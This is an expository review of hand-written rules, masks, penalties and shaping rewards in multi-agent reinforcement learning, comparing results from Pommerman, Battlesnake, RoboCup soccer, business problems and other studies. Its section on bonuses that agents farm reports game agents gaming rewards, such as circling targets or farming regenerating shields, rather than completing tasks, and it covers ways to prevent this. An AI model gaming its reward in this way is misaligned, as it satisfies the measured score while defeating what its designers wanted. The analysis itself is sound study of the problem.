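To measure the mask's effect, Ye and colleagues started from a base version without the mask, target attention (which helps the network choose whom to attack), or an LSTM (a type of network with memory, which helps it learn sequences of skills). They then added these components one at a time and played the resulting versions against the base version.

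| Version | Wins against base | Time to converge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | – | 80 hours |
| Base + mask | 50.5% | 65 hours |
| Base + target attention | 75% | 90 hours |
| Base + LSTM | 73% | 100 hours |
| All three | 90% | 80 hours |

The mask cut training time by 19% but did not make the agent stronger. This is expected of a legality rule, since an unmasked agent with enough time can learn which buttons do nothing. The other two components made the agent stronger but slowed its training.

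Training one hero took 48 GPUs and 18,000 CPU cores, so the fifteen hours the mask saved amount to about 720 GPU-hours and 270,000 core-hours.

The evidence is thin, though. The comparison covers a single hero, and Ye and colleagues give one figure per version, without the number of games or the variation between training runs. They also didn't test the full agent with only the mask removed, so its wins against five professional players and in 2,096 of 2,100 public matches can't be credited to the mask. The mask may also have shortened the full agent's training, which took no longer than the base version's even though target attention and the LSTM added 10 and 20 hours when tested separately.

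### Pommerman: surviving one's own bombs

Hand-written rules matter more in Pommerman, because an untrained agent usually kills itself before it learns anything. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board, behind wooden walls they have to blast through. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or place a bomb, which explodes ten steps later. The flames last two steps and kill any agent they reach, including the one that placed the bomb.

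In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how likely an agent that acts at random is to kill itself with its own bomb. After placing its only bomb, the agent picks among five actions at each of the next nine steps, which gives $5^9$, or 1,953,125, equally likely sequences. An agent in a given cell after $t$ steps must have been, after $t-1$ steps, in a cell from which one of the five actions leads there, so the sequences that end in each cell can be counted one step at a time. The probability of suicide is the share of sequences that end within reach of the flames.

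On a typical starting board, this probability was 0.38, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.46 for the four agents. It is still 0.16 in the best case, where the agent is in the middle of an empty board, which never occurs in a real game. In the worst case, the agent is in a corridor with wood on both sides and a bomb with a long range, and only one of the 1,953,125 action sequences is safe.

An agent may need about eight bombs to reach its opponents. At a 40% risk of death per bomb, it survives all eight with probability $0.6^8$, or 1.7%. The game gives no reward until the end, so an untrained agent sees many deaths after bombs and almost no wins. Policy-gradient training then makes bombing less likely, even though an agent can't win by its own efforts without it. A reward penalty stops exploration in a similar way, but here the punishment comes from the game itself.

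Gao and colleagues wrote a module that prunes fatal actions. For each action, it finds the cell the agent would end up in and the fewest steps from there to a cell outside every bomb's range. If a bomb would explode before the agent could reach that cell, the module removes the action. It treats cells the agent can't see as walls and bombs as stationary.

They trained agents with PPO, with and without the pruning module, against opponents that never move. The agents also received small extra rewards, such as 0.01 for destroying a piece of wood and 0.5 for killing an opponent. Without pruning, the success rate stayed at zero for 5,000 iterations of 80 games each, or 400,000 games over five days. With pruning, the agents learned to win in free-for-all games and in teams of two.

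This is the clearest multi-agent case in which a rule determined whether agents learned at all. However, the unpruned agent may have failed partly because of its discount factor of 0.9. At that setting, a win 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its value, while a death ten steps after placing a bomb counts for 35%. Giving more weight to distant rewards might have made bombing more worthwhile, though the agent would still have had to survive long enough to win.

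The agents trained against motionless opponents also did well against SimpleAgent, the game's rule-based baseline. One of them won 42% of 300 free-for-all games against three SimpleAgents, where an equally strong player would win about 25%. A team of two won 70% of 300 games. Some of these wins probably came from SimpleAgents blowing themselves up.

### The Skynet filter

An early version of this module went into Skynet, which Gao and colleagues entered in the 2018 Pommerman team competition. Its filter had four rules:

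| Rule | Type |
| --- | --- |
| Do not move into a cell that will be in flames on the next step | safety |
| Do not move into a cell from which there is no escape | safety |
| Do not place a bomb when a teammate is closer than the two agents' combined blast range | heuristic |
| Do not place a bomb while standing within range of an earlier bomb | heuristic |

The filter and the network together took about 3 of the 100 milliseconds allowed per move. Gao and colleagues kept the filter simple by treating moving bombs as stationary.

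Skynet finished second among the learning agents in a competition with 25 participants. Navocado, which won that category, also combined learned networks with hand-written code, using a search algorithm. Skynet's ranking doesn't measure how much the filter helped, because Gao and colleagues report no version trained without it, and they also used extra rewards and progressively harder opponents.

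Skynet's training results give an indirect measure of how much the rules helped. Skynet won about 70% of its games against motionless opponents. Against opponents that moved at random, with the four rules filtering their actions, its win rate stayed below 20%, and almost all the other games were draws. So the four rules and random movement were enough to keep at least one opponent alive in most games.

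### Adding a filter after training

Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, measured what a filter adds to a finished policy. They first trained a network to imitate SimpleAgent, using 50,000 recorded games, and then trained it with PPO for another 100,000. They also wrote two rules that can override its actions:

- The *action filter* steps in when the chosen action would take the agent into flames or an imminent blast. It tries other directions at random until it finds one that wouldn't.
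- *Jitter correction* steps in when the agent is stuck on one cell or keeps moving back and forth between two. It lets SimpleAgent choose the next two or three moves.

The network had learned the back-and-forth movement from SimpleAgent. Meisheri and colleagues tested teams with each combination of rules in about 1,000 games against SimpleAgents. The table compares the fully trained network with the one trained only by imitation.

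| Rules during the test | PPO: wins | PPO: losses | Imitation only: wins | Imitation only: losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.7% | 37.9% | 33.1% | 41.8% |
| Action filter | 62.2% | 7.9% | 60.3% | 9.9% |
| Jitter correction | 42.6% | 45.0% | 36.1% | 49.8% |
| Both | 77.8% | 8.8% | 75.6% | 12.6% |

Adding the action filter to the PPO team raised its wins from 35% to 62% and cut its losses from 38% to 8%. The network was the same in both tests, so the entire gain came from the filter.

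In three of the four rows, 100,000 games of PPO training raised the win rate by about two points, roughly the sampling error for tests of this size. Training did reduce losses by two to five points. But a rule that checks for imminent flames helped far more than reinforcement learning did, at least against this opponent.

Part of the gain depends on SimpleAgent's tendency to blow itself up. When Meisheri and colleagues gave the SimpleAgents the action filter too, the filtered PPO team won 52% of its games, down from 62%.

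Games against motionless opponents show each rule's effect more precisely. These opponents never place bombs, so a team can lose to them only by killing itself.

| Rules during the test | Wins | Losses | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9% | 13.8% | 68.1% |
| Action filter | 34.7% | 0.3% | 65.0% |
| Jitter correction | 61.4% | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| Both | 90.4% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

The filter nearly eliminated suicide but still left 65% of games drawn, because agents survived by shuffling between two cells and never reached their opponents. Jitter correction got the agents moving, but more of them then died from their own bombs. The two rules raised the win rate by 17 and 44 points when used separately and by 73 points when used together, because the filter helped more once the agents were taking risks.

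With both rules on, the PPO team also beat Skynet in 45% of games and lost 13%. There is no result against Skynet without the rules.

### Why the filter ran in only 30% of training games

Meisheri and colleagues also used the filter during training, so that agents would live long enough to practise higher-level skills. But they applied it in only 30% of the trajectories (recorded runs of play) in each batch, and jitter correction in 10%, because both rules replace actions after the policy has chosen them.

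PPO assumes that its data come from the policy it is updating or a very similar one. A policy trained by imitation gives nearly all its probability to one action. Suppose it chooses "left" with probability 0.996, the filter blocks that move, and the agent goes "up", which had a probability of 0.001. If the result is good and the learning algorithm credits it to "up", it raises the logit for "up" with almost full weight. Without the filter, this would happen once in a thousand visits to that state. With the filter, it may happen on about every third visit, depending on which direction the filter picks, and successive policies then differ too much.

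Meisheri and colleagues tracked this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and found that allowing large values degraded the policy. The policy stayed stable when they ran the rules in only a minority of trajectories. They also limited PPO's probability ratio to within 1% of its starting value, instead of the usual 20%. A mask inside the policy would avoid this difference.

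They also trained a second agent without the filter or jitter correction, and it stopped placing bombs. It stayed in its own quarter of the board and won mainly when its opponents killed themselves or its teammate killed them. The main PPO team with jitter correction but no filter still lost 69% of its games against a team of these agents. Since these opponents didn't use bombs, the PPO team must have blown itself up in nearly all of those losses. With only the action filter on, the PPO team lost 1% of its games, won 3% and drew the rest.

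The missing filter could explain why the agent gave up bombing, as the suicide calculation would suggest, but the agent also differed from the main agent in other ways. It didn't train against progressively harder opponents or get the modified reward, which gave partial credit for killing one enemy. It also had an active teammate, whereas the main agent's teammate killed itself at the start of every training game, so shared rewards may have taught this agent to be passive. No agent differed from the main one only in the filter, so the study measures the filter's effect during play but not its effect on learning.

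### Battlesnake: different winners in training and in play

Chung and colleagues (2020) compared all three devices in one game, using the rule against reversing. Five snakes trained together on an 11 × 11 board, and the researchers measured progress by game length, the number of turns the longest-lived snake survived. After 10 million steps, games lasted more than 350 turns with reversals masked, about 300 with moves into walls masked, and just over 250 with no rule. Snakes penalized for reversing also survived for less time than snakes whose reversals were masked.

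The penalty had little effect on how often snakes reversed. Reversals were the main cause of death at first. Their average number fell from about 10 to about 3 within the first million steps, and it fell only slightly further with the penalty than without it. This makes sense because a snake already loses 1 point when it dies.

Chung and colleagues then picked one trained snake per method and entered the four in Battlesnake's online arena. The override snake used the same network as the snake with no rule. In the first test, all four snakes played in each of 30 games. The last survivor got 4 points, the next got 3, and so on. In the second, each pair played 10 games one-on-one, so each snake played 30 games.

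| Snake | Average score, four-player games | Deaths from reversing | One-on-one wins out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 2.20 | 26.6% | 13 |
| Mask | 2.53 | 0% | 9 |
| Penalty | 2.90 | 13.3% | 17 |
| Override | 2.33 | 0% | 21 |

The snakes ranked differently in the four-player and one-on-one tests, although Chung and colleagues write that the two tests agree and that the snake with no rule did worst. In the four-player games, the penalized snake scored best, even though it still sometimes died by reversing. The masked snake came second and the snake with the override came third. In the one-on-one games, the snake with the override won most often, and the masked snake came last, behind the snake with no rule.

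In the individual pairings, the override snake beat the penalized one 9–1, and the penalized snake beat the one with no rule 7–3. But the snake with no rule beat the override snake 6–4, even though both used the same network. That last result is probably chance. Reversing is always fatal, so replacing a reversal with another move can't make a snake worse. In ten games between equal players, a given player wins four or fewer 38% of the time.

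Chance could also explain the ranking in the four-player games. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the masked and penalized snakes, so with 30 games the gap of 0.37 between them is about one standard error. The gap of 0.70 between the penalized snake and the one with no rule is a little over two standard errors, so it is more likely to be real.

Two snakes trained in the same way from different random starting weights can turn out quite differently. The experiment trained only one snake per method, so even a real difference between the snakes could be due to luck in training rather than the method.

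Chung and colleagues suggest that overwriting actions may have introduced poor moves. An override could do this by substituting a bad move, but that can't explain the masked snake's results, because that snake always used its own network's output to choose among the remaining moves. The mask also removed no good moves, since reversing is never a good move. The masked snake probably had more practice too, because each snake trained for 2,500 games and masked snakes had longer games. The penalty hardly changed how often snakes reversed in training, so it is unlikely to have made them play much better. The most likely explanation is that the penalized snake happened to train well.

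In the arena, the mask and the override prevented every reversal, but the penalty did not. The training curves suggest that masking lengthens games, but every snake in a masked game benefits from the mask, so longer games don't show that a masked snake would beat an unmasked one.

### Studies since 2020

Masks have since become a routine part of many systems, and developers often include one without testing what it adds. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a mask makes an agent keep the current traffic-light phase when the signal constraints require it. Zhou and colleagues mask delivery tasks that a drone couldn't reach in time or within its range, but report no run without the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues cite work by other researchers that extends the method to continuous actions and to masks learned from data.

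In the available comparisons, rules most often helped by speeding up learning. Ali and colleagues (2025) trained agents to assign tasks to workstations on an assembly line, rewarding them only when every task was finished. PPO found the optimal schedule within about 400 episodes when it used a mask, but never converged on it when it used a penalty for infeasible assignments instead.

This result agrees with those from Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, but it doesn't confirm them for multi-agent learning. Although the paper is about multi-agent learning, the comparison used its centralized version, in which one agent makes all the assignments. The problem also had only three workstations and five tasks, and Ali and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty. The penalized agent may have learned to assign nothing, a familiar problem with penalties, since assigning nothing breaks no rule.

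The multi-agent version trains faster. Under the workstations' capacity limits, the central agent chooses among 336 possible assignments at each step, while separate agents for the three workstations choose among 6, 26 and 6. Training time fell from 21 to 11 minutes on this problem, and from 105 to 25 minutes with 15 workstations and 10 tasks. Both versions used masks, so the speedup comes from dividing the problem among agents.

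*Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics* (2026) reports a similar comparison for automated vehicles in a factory. With a mask, the reward rose steadily and levelled off after 200,000 steps. Without one, it stayed unstable and never reached the same level. Here too, a single agent may have scheduled all the vehicles.

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews work on mobile robots, cars and traffic lights and concludes that masks consistently speed up learning and make it safer. In the traffic-light work it describes, masked PPO agents also earned higher rewards. These are second-hand summaries of quite different experiments, and studies in which the mask made no difference may not have been published.

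A heuristic mask can speed up learning but limit the final score. In *Dynamic Mask Enhanced Intelligent Multi-UAV Deployment for Urban Vehicular Networks*, Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a team of drones to hover over road junctions and relay signals between cars. They used QMIX, a value-based method that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. A formula scores every junction for each drone. Junctions score higher if they are close and would connect more groups of cars, and lower if they already have coverage. The mask lets the drone choose only from the $N$ junctions with the highest scores.

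With $N$ fixed, the drones learned quickly but then got stuck on a mediocre strategy. Cao and colleagues also tried increasing $N$ in proportion to training progress. In episode $s$ of $S$, each drone could choose from a fraction $s/S$ of all junctions, so it started close to the greedy formula and ended with no restriction. The drones again learned quickly, and they ended up with a better policy. The two versions differ only in the schedule, so comparing them is a fair test of relaxing the mask.

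Cao and colleagues report 18.2% better connectivity and 66.6% lower energy use than existing algorithms, but their study doesn't isolate the effect of using a mask. The unmasked system, which learned slowly and erratically, was a different algorithm. Other differences between the systems may explain some of the gains.

In one recent multi-agent study, removing a heuristic clearly worsened the final score. The agents in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) move between the nodes of a network and try to keep uncertainty about them low. The heuristic is modelled on a control barrier function, a mathematical condition for keeping a system within safe limits. Without it, average uncertainty rose from 1,736 to 3,006. The average time that nodes were neglected rose from 1,177 to 10,001, with a standard deviation of zero, which suggests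 that every run hit an upper limit. Uncertainty also varied widely within each version, with standard deviations of 895 and 994. A statistical test across all the versions gave a p-value of 0.012, which shows only that some of them differ.

The evidence on violations is more consistent. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) describes agents that navigate to targets while a screening layer corrects any velocity that would cause a collision. When the researchers removed this layer, the collision rate reached 45% in one test setting. The shields described earlier prevented every collision but did not consistently increase reward.

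In *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for power grid control, a hand-written rule decides when the learned policy acts. The policy makes decisions only when a power line exceeds a safety threshold. The rest of the time, the rule either does nothing or restores the grid's original layout, as human operators usually prefer. *RL2Grid* reports better performance and faster learning with this rule, and explains that agents have trouble finding the restoring actions on their own among so many options. This evidence probably also concerns a single controller.

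Competition results also suggest that hand-written knowledge remains useful. In CAGE Challenge 4, a cyber-defence contest, several agents each protected part of a computer network. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the best entry without heuristics came fifth overall, so all four entries ahead of it used them. But the teams also differed in many other ways, so the ranking can't show how well the top four would have done without their rules.

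## When does a rule make the final policy worse?

A mask does not worsen the best policy available to a single agent if, in every state the agent can reach under the mask, it allows at least one action that is optimal in the original, unmasked problem. An agent that always takes such an action follows an optimal policy for the original problem.

Whether a mask makes the policy worse depends on whether it leaves an action as good as the best one it removes, not on how many it removes. Deleting nine good actions out of ten is harmless if the tenth is just as good, but deleting even one can hurt the policy if the remaining actions are worse. For example, a snake's mask that wrongly forbids a safe move onto a tail usually does no harm on an open board, because another move is typically as good.

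If the condition fails, the mask can lower a single agent's best possible return but never raise it, because the agent maximizes over fewer actions. *Planning under periodic observations* (2022) proves this for the problem it studies, but the same reasoning applies generally.

### How much a wrong mask can cost

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$ without the mask, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The cost of the mask's restriction in that state is

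$$\delta(s) = V^*(s) - \max_{a \text{ allowed}} Q^*(s,a)$$

Suppose this is never more than $e$, and the agent always takes the allowed action with the highest $Q^*$. It loses at most $e$ on the current step, plus whatever it loses from the next state onwards, discounted by $\gamma$. If $L$ is the largest total loss from any state, then $L \le e + \gamma L$, so

$$L \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $e = 0.01$, the total loss is at most 0.1 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 1 for $\gamma = 0.99$. For $\gamma = 0.999$ the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful in a game where a win scores 1 and a defeat scores −1.

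The bound assumes that the rule causes its largest loss on every step. This agent's actual loss is the discounted sum of $\delta(s)$ over the states it visits. If a rule causes a loss of 0.01 on one step in fifty, the total loss is about 0.02 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an adversary to mask one player's legal actions in several small two-player games. In one game, a chase on a 5 × 5 grid, the prey tries to reach a goal before a predator catches it. The prey's average reward was 0.70 with no mask. With "up" always removed, the prey found other routes and averaged 0.71. When the adversary chose which action to remove in each state, the average fell to −0.58.

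Kujur estimates the damage from masking a state as the probability of reaching it times the gap in value between the best action and the forced one. Against a fixed opponent, this product is the maximum damage, though the paper states it as the minimum. The damage can be smaller because a player can avoid a state where the mask would hurt it, as the prey did.

### When other agents adapt

With several agents, the bound on the loss holds only while the others' policies stay fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, every action earns 0 on average against an opponent who chooses at random. A rule against playing rock therefore has $e = 0$, and the bound gives a total loss of 0. But an opponent who learns of the rule will stop playing paper and mix rock and scissors. The masked player then does best by playing paper a third of the time and scissors the rest, which loses a third of a point per round on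 average.

*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) defines a "restricted best response" as the best policy an agent's limits allow, given the other agents' policies. The bound compares this response with the unrestricted best response to the same policies. It doesn't cover the new equilibrium the agents may reach once they all adapt.

Kujur's results on adaptation are mixed. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, a mask applied only during testing lowered the player's average result from +0.05 to −0.58. When both sides kept training under a mask, the result fell to −2.65. The masked player was also learning, so the opponent probably learned to exploit the restriction. In an even smaller poker game, the masked player lost 0.98 per hand to an opponent that adapted and 0.84 to one that didn't, but the second figure has a margin of error of 0.36, which is larger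 than the difference between them.

A restriction can even help the agent it applies to. If a mask forbids robot A to wait at the doorway, robot B learns to give way and A gets through every time. In one of Kujur's games, where two agents compete to collect resources, always removing "up" from one player's actions raised that player's score by 0.32. The paper doesn't explain the gain, which could also come from easier learning with fewer actions.

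### Why a slightly wrong mask can still help

Trained agents rarely reach the best possible return, so a mask that lowers this limit can still improve the policy an agent ends up with. *What can I do here?* (2020) analyses a single agent that learns a model of its environment from $n$ samples per action and plans with it, considering only some of the actions in each state. Its loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(E + 2\gamma\epsilon), \qquad E = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2NK/p)}{2n}}$$

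Here $\epsilon$ measures how inaccurately the restricted model describes the environment, and $E$ is the error from limited data. $N$ is the number of remaining state-action pairs, $K$ is the number of policies to choose among, and $p$ is the probability that the bound fails. With 100 states, cutting the actions in each state from ten to two reduces $E$ by about 43%, as much as tripling the data would. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) finds the same trade-off for actions that last several steps.

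The benefit shrinks as $n$ grows, while the error $\epsilon$ remains. A rule that helps the agent after a million training steps may therefore reduce its performance after a hundred million.

### Three business problems

Stappert and colleagues tested masks on three business problems, each with a single agent trained by PPO. The masks helped greatly in two and gave mixed results in the third.

**Peak-load control.** A company pays heavily if its electricity use reaches a limit of 1.24 in any 15-minute period. It can turn off the air conditioning to reduce the load, but only three times a day. The agent observes the last period's load, a forecast for the next one and the number of switch-offs left. At the end of the day, it gets +1 if the load stayed below the limit and −1 if it didn't. The mask allows a switch-off only when the forecast is at or above a threshold. The table shows the share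 of 100 test days on which the agent kept the load below the limit after a million training steps.

| Forecast noise | No mask, or threshold up to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

An untrained agent that switches off half the time uses up its three allowed switch-offs in about an hour and a half. It then has none left for the peak, so it hardly ever gets a success to learn from. The mask allows switch-offs only in periods when they might matter.

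The strictest mask also sometimes forbids a switch-off that the company needs. With the heaviest noise, this happens in about 40% of periods with a true load of 1.30, because the forecast is below 1.20. The strictest mask still gave the best results because agents with looser masks learned so little.

The 100% score is little evidence of what learning added. With exact forecasts, a program that switches off whenever the forecast reaches 1.24 would also succeed every day, and Stappert and colleagues didn't compare the agent with such a rule. They also didn't try thresholds above the limit. A threshold of 1.30 would forbid switching off at a load of 1.27, and one such period is enough to fail the day.

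In paint-shop scheduling, the agent reorders cars in a buffer to reduce colour changes. The buffers ranged from two lanes of two cars to eight lanes of eight, with 5, 10 or 15 colours and ten random sequences of 100 cars for each size. In the largest buffer, agents with all four masks made about half as many colour changes as agents with none. In the smallest, the masks made almost no difference, probably because the agent has only four actions there, compared with 16 in the largest.

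Agents with more masks generally did better, even when the masks included the unproven storage heuristic. Masks also sped up learning. With 10 colours and a 4 × 4 buffer, the unmasked agent needed 500,000 steps to earn a positive reward, while an agent with only the mask against impossible actions earned one from the first episode. The unmasked agent lost 10 points for each impossible action, so here too a mask worked better than a penalty.

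**Inventory control.** The agent orders goods to meet random demand that averages 5 items per period. Holding an item costs 1 per period, and a lost sale costs either 1 or 4. Orders arrive after four periods or after a random delay of one to eight. The two masks, described earlier, use the base-stock heuristic, which orders enough to bring stock up to a target. One mask allows orders within 10 of the heuristic's recommendation, and the other allows any order at least as large as the recommendation. The table gives the average cost per period.

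| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Within 10 | At least as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The masks raised costs by 4% to 16% when lost sales were cheap and lowered them by 2% to 5% when lost sales were expensive. The base-stock heuristic approaches the optimal policy as lost sales become more expensive. When a lost sale costs no more than storing an item for one period, keeping less stock and missing some sales is often cheaper.

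The one-sided mask did worst in the cheap case because it forbids small orders. Orders come in tens, so it also makes the agent round up. If the heuristic recommends one item, the agent must order at least ten, while the other mask also lets it order nothing.

Stappert and colleagues trained one policy per setting, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller differences, though it is less likely to explain the 16% increase.

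A driving experiment in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* also gave mixed results. A mask limited how far a simulated car could turn its steering wheel in one step. The success rate rose from 50% to 100% on straight routes but fell from 75% to 25% on routes with one turn. The mask also slowed learning: the agent needed 2.8 million steps to reach a set reward, up from 1.9 million without the mask. There were only four routes of each kind, and the agent always took its most probable action, so five runs on the same route are hardly independent. The drop from 75% to 25% may mean only that the agent failed on two more routes.

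### Good moves that team rules forbid

Hand-written rules for teams can forbid moves that only make sense with a teammate. *R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) turns the RoboCup 2D soccer simulator into a training environment for multi-agent learning. In its basic version, each player chooses among high-level actions such as shooting, three kinds of pass and dribbling in four directions, and hand-written checks determine which are available. If a strict check shows that the player can shoot, the mask removes every other action, including passes.

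A mask that forces a player to shoot whenever it has a shot is harmless only if shooting is always at least as good as any other action. A player with a shot from a narrow angle might do better to pass to a teammate in front of an open goal, but the mask forbids the pass.

Qin and colleagues trained agents with either all of their state-dependent masks on or all of them off. They used QMIX and MAPPO, a version of PPO whose value function takes the state of the whole field as input during training. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a goal, averaged over three training runs. All the agents also got a shaping reward for moving the ball into more dangerous positions.

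| Scenario | Attackers | MAPPO, masks | MAPPO, no masks | QMIX, masks | QMIX, no masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty Goal | one | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Blocked Shot | one | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Support Option | several | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Passing Lane | several | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Compact Defense | several | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

MAPPO scored more often without the masks in four of the five scenarios. Only the gap in Blocked Shot is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and it appeared again without the shaping reward (0.69 with masks and 0.86 without masks).

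Blocked Shot has a single attacker, so missed passes can't explain the loss. The shooting rule is the most likely cause, because the other masks mostly remove actions the player can't carry out. It may have made the player shoot too early, when dribbling further would have given it a better chance. Confirming this would require a run with only the shooting rule removed.

The same masks were essential for QMIX. Without them, its player in Blocked Shot kept dribbling until the goalkeeper could catch the ball. MAPPO also needed the masks when it had no shaping reward. In the three scenarios with several attackers, it scored in 68%, 53% and 8% of episodes with masks and never without them. How much a rule helps therefore depends on the learning algorithm and on what other guidance the agents get.

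The Pommerman team Skynet had two rules about placing bombs that may also have blocked good moves. One forbade placing a bomb while standing within range of an earlier one. Two bombs close together can cut off more escape routes than one, so the rule prevented some traps.

The other rule forbids placing a bomb when a teammate is closer than the two agents' combined blast range, counted in steps along the grid. At the start of a game the combined range is 4, so the rule applies if the teammate is in any of the 24 nearest cells. Flames travel only along rows and columns, and a bomb of strength 2 reaches at most eight of those cells. The rule has some purpose, because the teammate could still walk into the flames before they disappear. But two agents have to be close to each other to corner an opponent together, and the rule stops them from attacking when they are.

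No experiment has tested either rule separately, so these drawbacks are only inferences. Gao and colleagues call the bomb rules "crude" and suggest replacing them with a search that checks whether the agent could escape after placing the bomb.

### Why errors in a mask stay hidden

A masked agent never tries the forbidden action, so its experience can't show that the action would have been better. More training doesn't help, because the forbidden action's logit gets no direct gradient and the value function learns only the returns possible under the rule. If every agent in self-play has the same mask, the agent never sees an opponent take the action either.

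The agents that Reboul and colleagues study learn whether an action is valid by trying it. A hand-written mask stops them from trying the actions it forbids, so they can't learn whether those actions are valid. The developer sees an agent that performs well and never breaks the rule, but can't tell from this whether the rule is right.

A penalty leaves some evidence that a rule is bad, because the agent occasionally breaks the rule and still receives the ordinary reward. If breaking the rule adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, training can favour breaking it. Even if it adds less, the developer can find the mistake by recording the penalty separately from the original reward.

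This evidence can be slow to collect. In the earlier example, moving next to a longer rival raises a snake's chance of winning from 30% to 40%. With rewards of +1 and −1, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 180 games with the move and 180 without it. If the penalty has reduced the move's probability to 1%, the snake needs about 18,000 visits to such positions to make the move 180 times. Comparing logged games can also be misleading, because a trained snake may break the rule mainly where it already has an advantage.

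### Bonuses that agents farm

Rules that promote behaviour can fail because agents collect the bonus instead of doing the task. Suppose a soccer team gets 1 point for a goal, which ends the episode, and 0.1 for each completed pass. If two players exchange a pass every five steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, passing forever is worth

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^5} \approx 2.0$$

This is twice the value of an immediate goal, so the best policy is never to score.

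*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a single agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, learned to hit targets along the course without finishing the race. It scored 20% higher than human players on average. *AI Finds A Way* compares this with a multi-agent case in which a cooperative team learned to exploit its opponents' regenerating shields. A team rewarded for damage can keep earning reward indefinitely by hitting a shield that grows back, but it can't if it kills the opponent.

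Agents farm a reward more often when it replenishes faster. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave single agents "needs", such as grasping an object, that grow over time until the agent satisfies them. In a task about finding a key and opening a door, some agents farmed the reward by repeatedly picking up an object and dropping it. None of 20 agents did this when the needs grew at a rate of 1/160, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, the farming agents averaged between 137 and 184 pickup attempts.

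The reward in the driving experiment has a similar weakness. A car could earn up to 150 points per step for staying in its lane, pointing the right way, keeping a sensible speed and being near the goal. Reaching the goal gave a one-time 200 points and ended the episode. On the routes with one turn, the car with the steering mask earned more reward than the unmasked car (53,974 against 45,105) while reaching the goal a third as often. Both earned about 97 points per step, so the masked car earned more because it drove for longer. The reward gave it little incentive to finish the route, though this doesn't prove that it learned to avoid the goal.

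Developers can prevent farming by rewarding each achievement only once. *Google Research Football* (2019), a soccer environment, gives a team 0.1 the first time it brings the ball into each of several zones on the way to the opponent's goal, up to a total of 1. A team that scores also receives any of this reward it hasn't yet collected, so it loses nothing by shooting early. Qin and colleagues give a reward only when the ball reaches a more dangerous position than any earlier in the episode. In Skynet, an agent gets 0.001 for entering a cell that isn't on a list of the last 121 visited. The board has 121 cells, so walking in circles earns nothing after the first lap.

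Another method is to finish training on the real objective. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) lists bonuses for passing and possession among its shaping rewards. It uses shaping first, then only the scoring reward, to avoid constraining what the agents learn. *CooT* (2025) describes gradually reducing bonuses for intermediate steps to zero during training on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

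A shaping bonus can be far from the best one even if agents don't exploit it. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) used a language model to write new shaping rewards for SMAX, a team combat game whose built-in shaping pays for reducing enemies' health. The new rewards raised the average win rate from 51.0% to 89.9% in two scenarios that the language model hadn't seen. Two simpler ways of using the language model reached 84.2% and 79.2%, so most of the gain came from replacing the built-in reward. Both kinds of shaping stayed at full strength throughout training, and the built-in reward might have done better if Urgun had reduced it along the way.

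### How to test a rule

The most direct test is to train agents with and without the rule, keeping everything else the same, and compare them on the original reward, excluding penalties and bonuses. Each version needs several training runs, which should continue until learning levels off, because a heuristic mask often helps early in training but hurts performance later. Removing one rule at a time shows which rule is responsible for a worse policy. The *R2D-RL* results could not show this.

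In a competitive game, the test should also include opponents that don't follow the rule. Masking lengthened Battlesnake training games, for example, but the masked snake won the fewest one-on-one games in the arena. A developer needs about 800 games per version to detect a change in win rate from 50% to 55% at two standard errors, and more games don't make up for having only one training run.

Testing a rule at several levels of strictness gives more information than only switching it on and off. In the peak-load problem, results were still improving at the strictest setting in most rows of the table. In the inventory problem, a developer could widen the allowed range around the heuristic and see whether costs fell.

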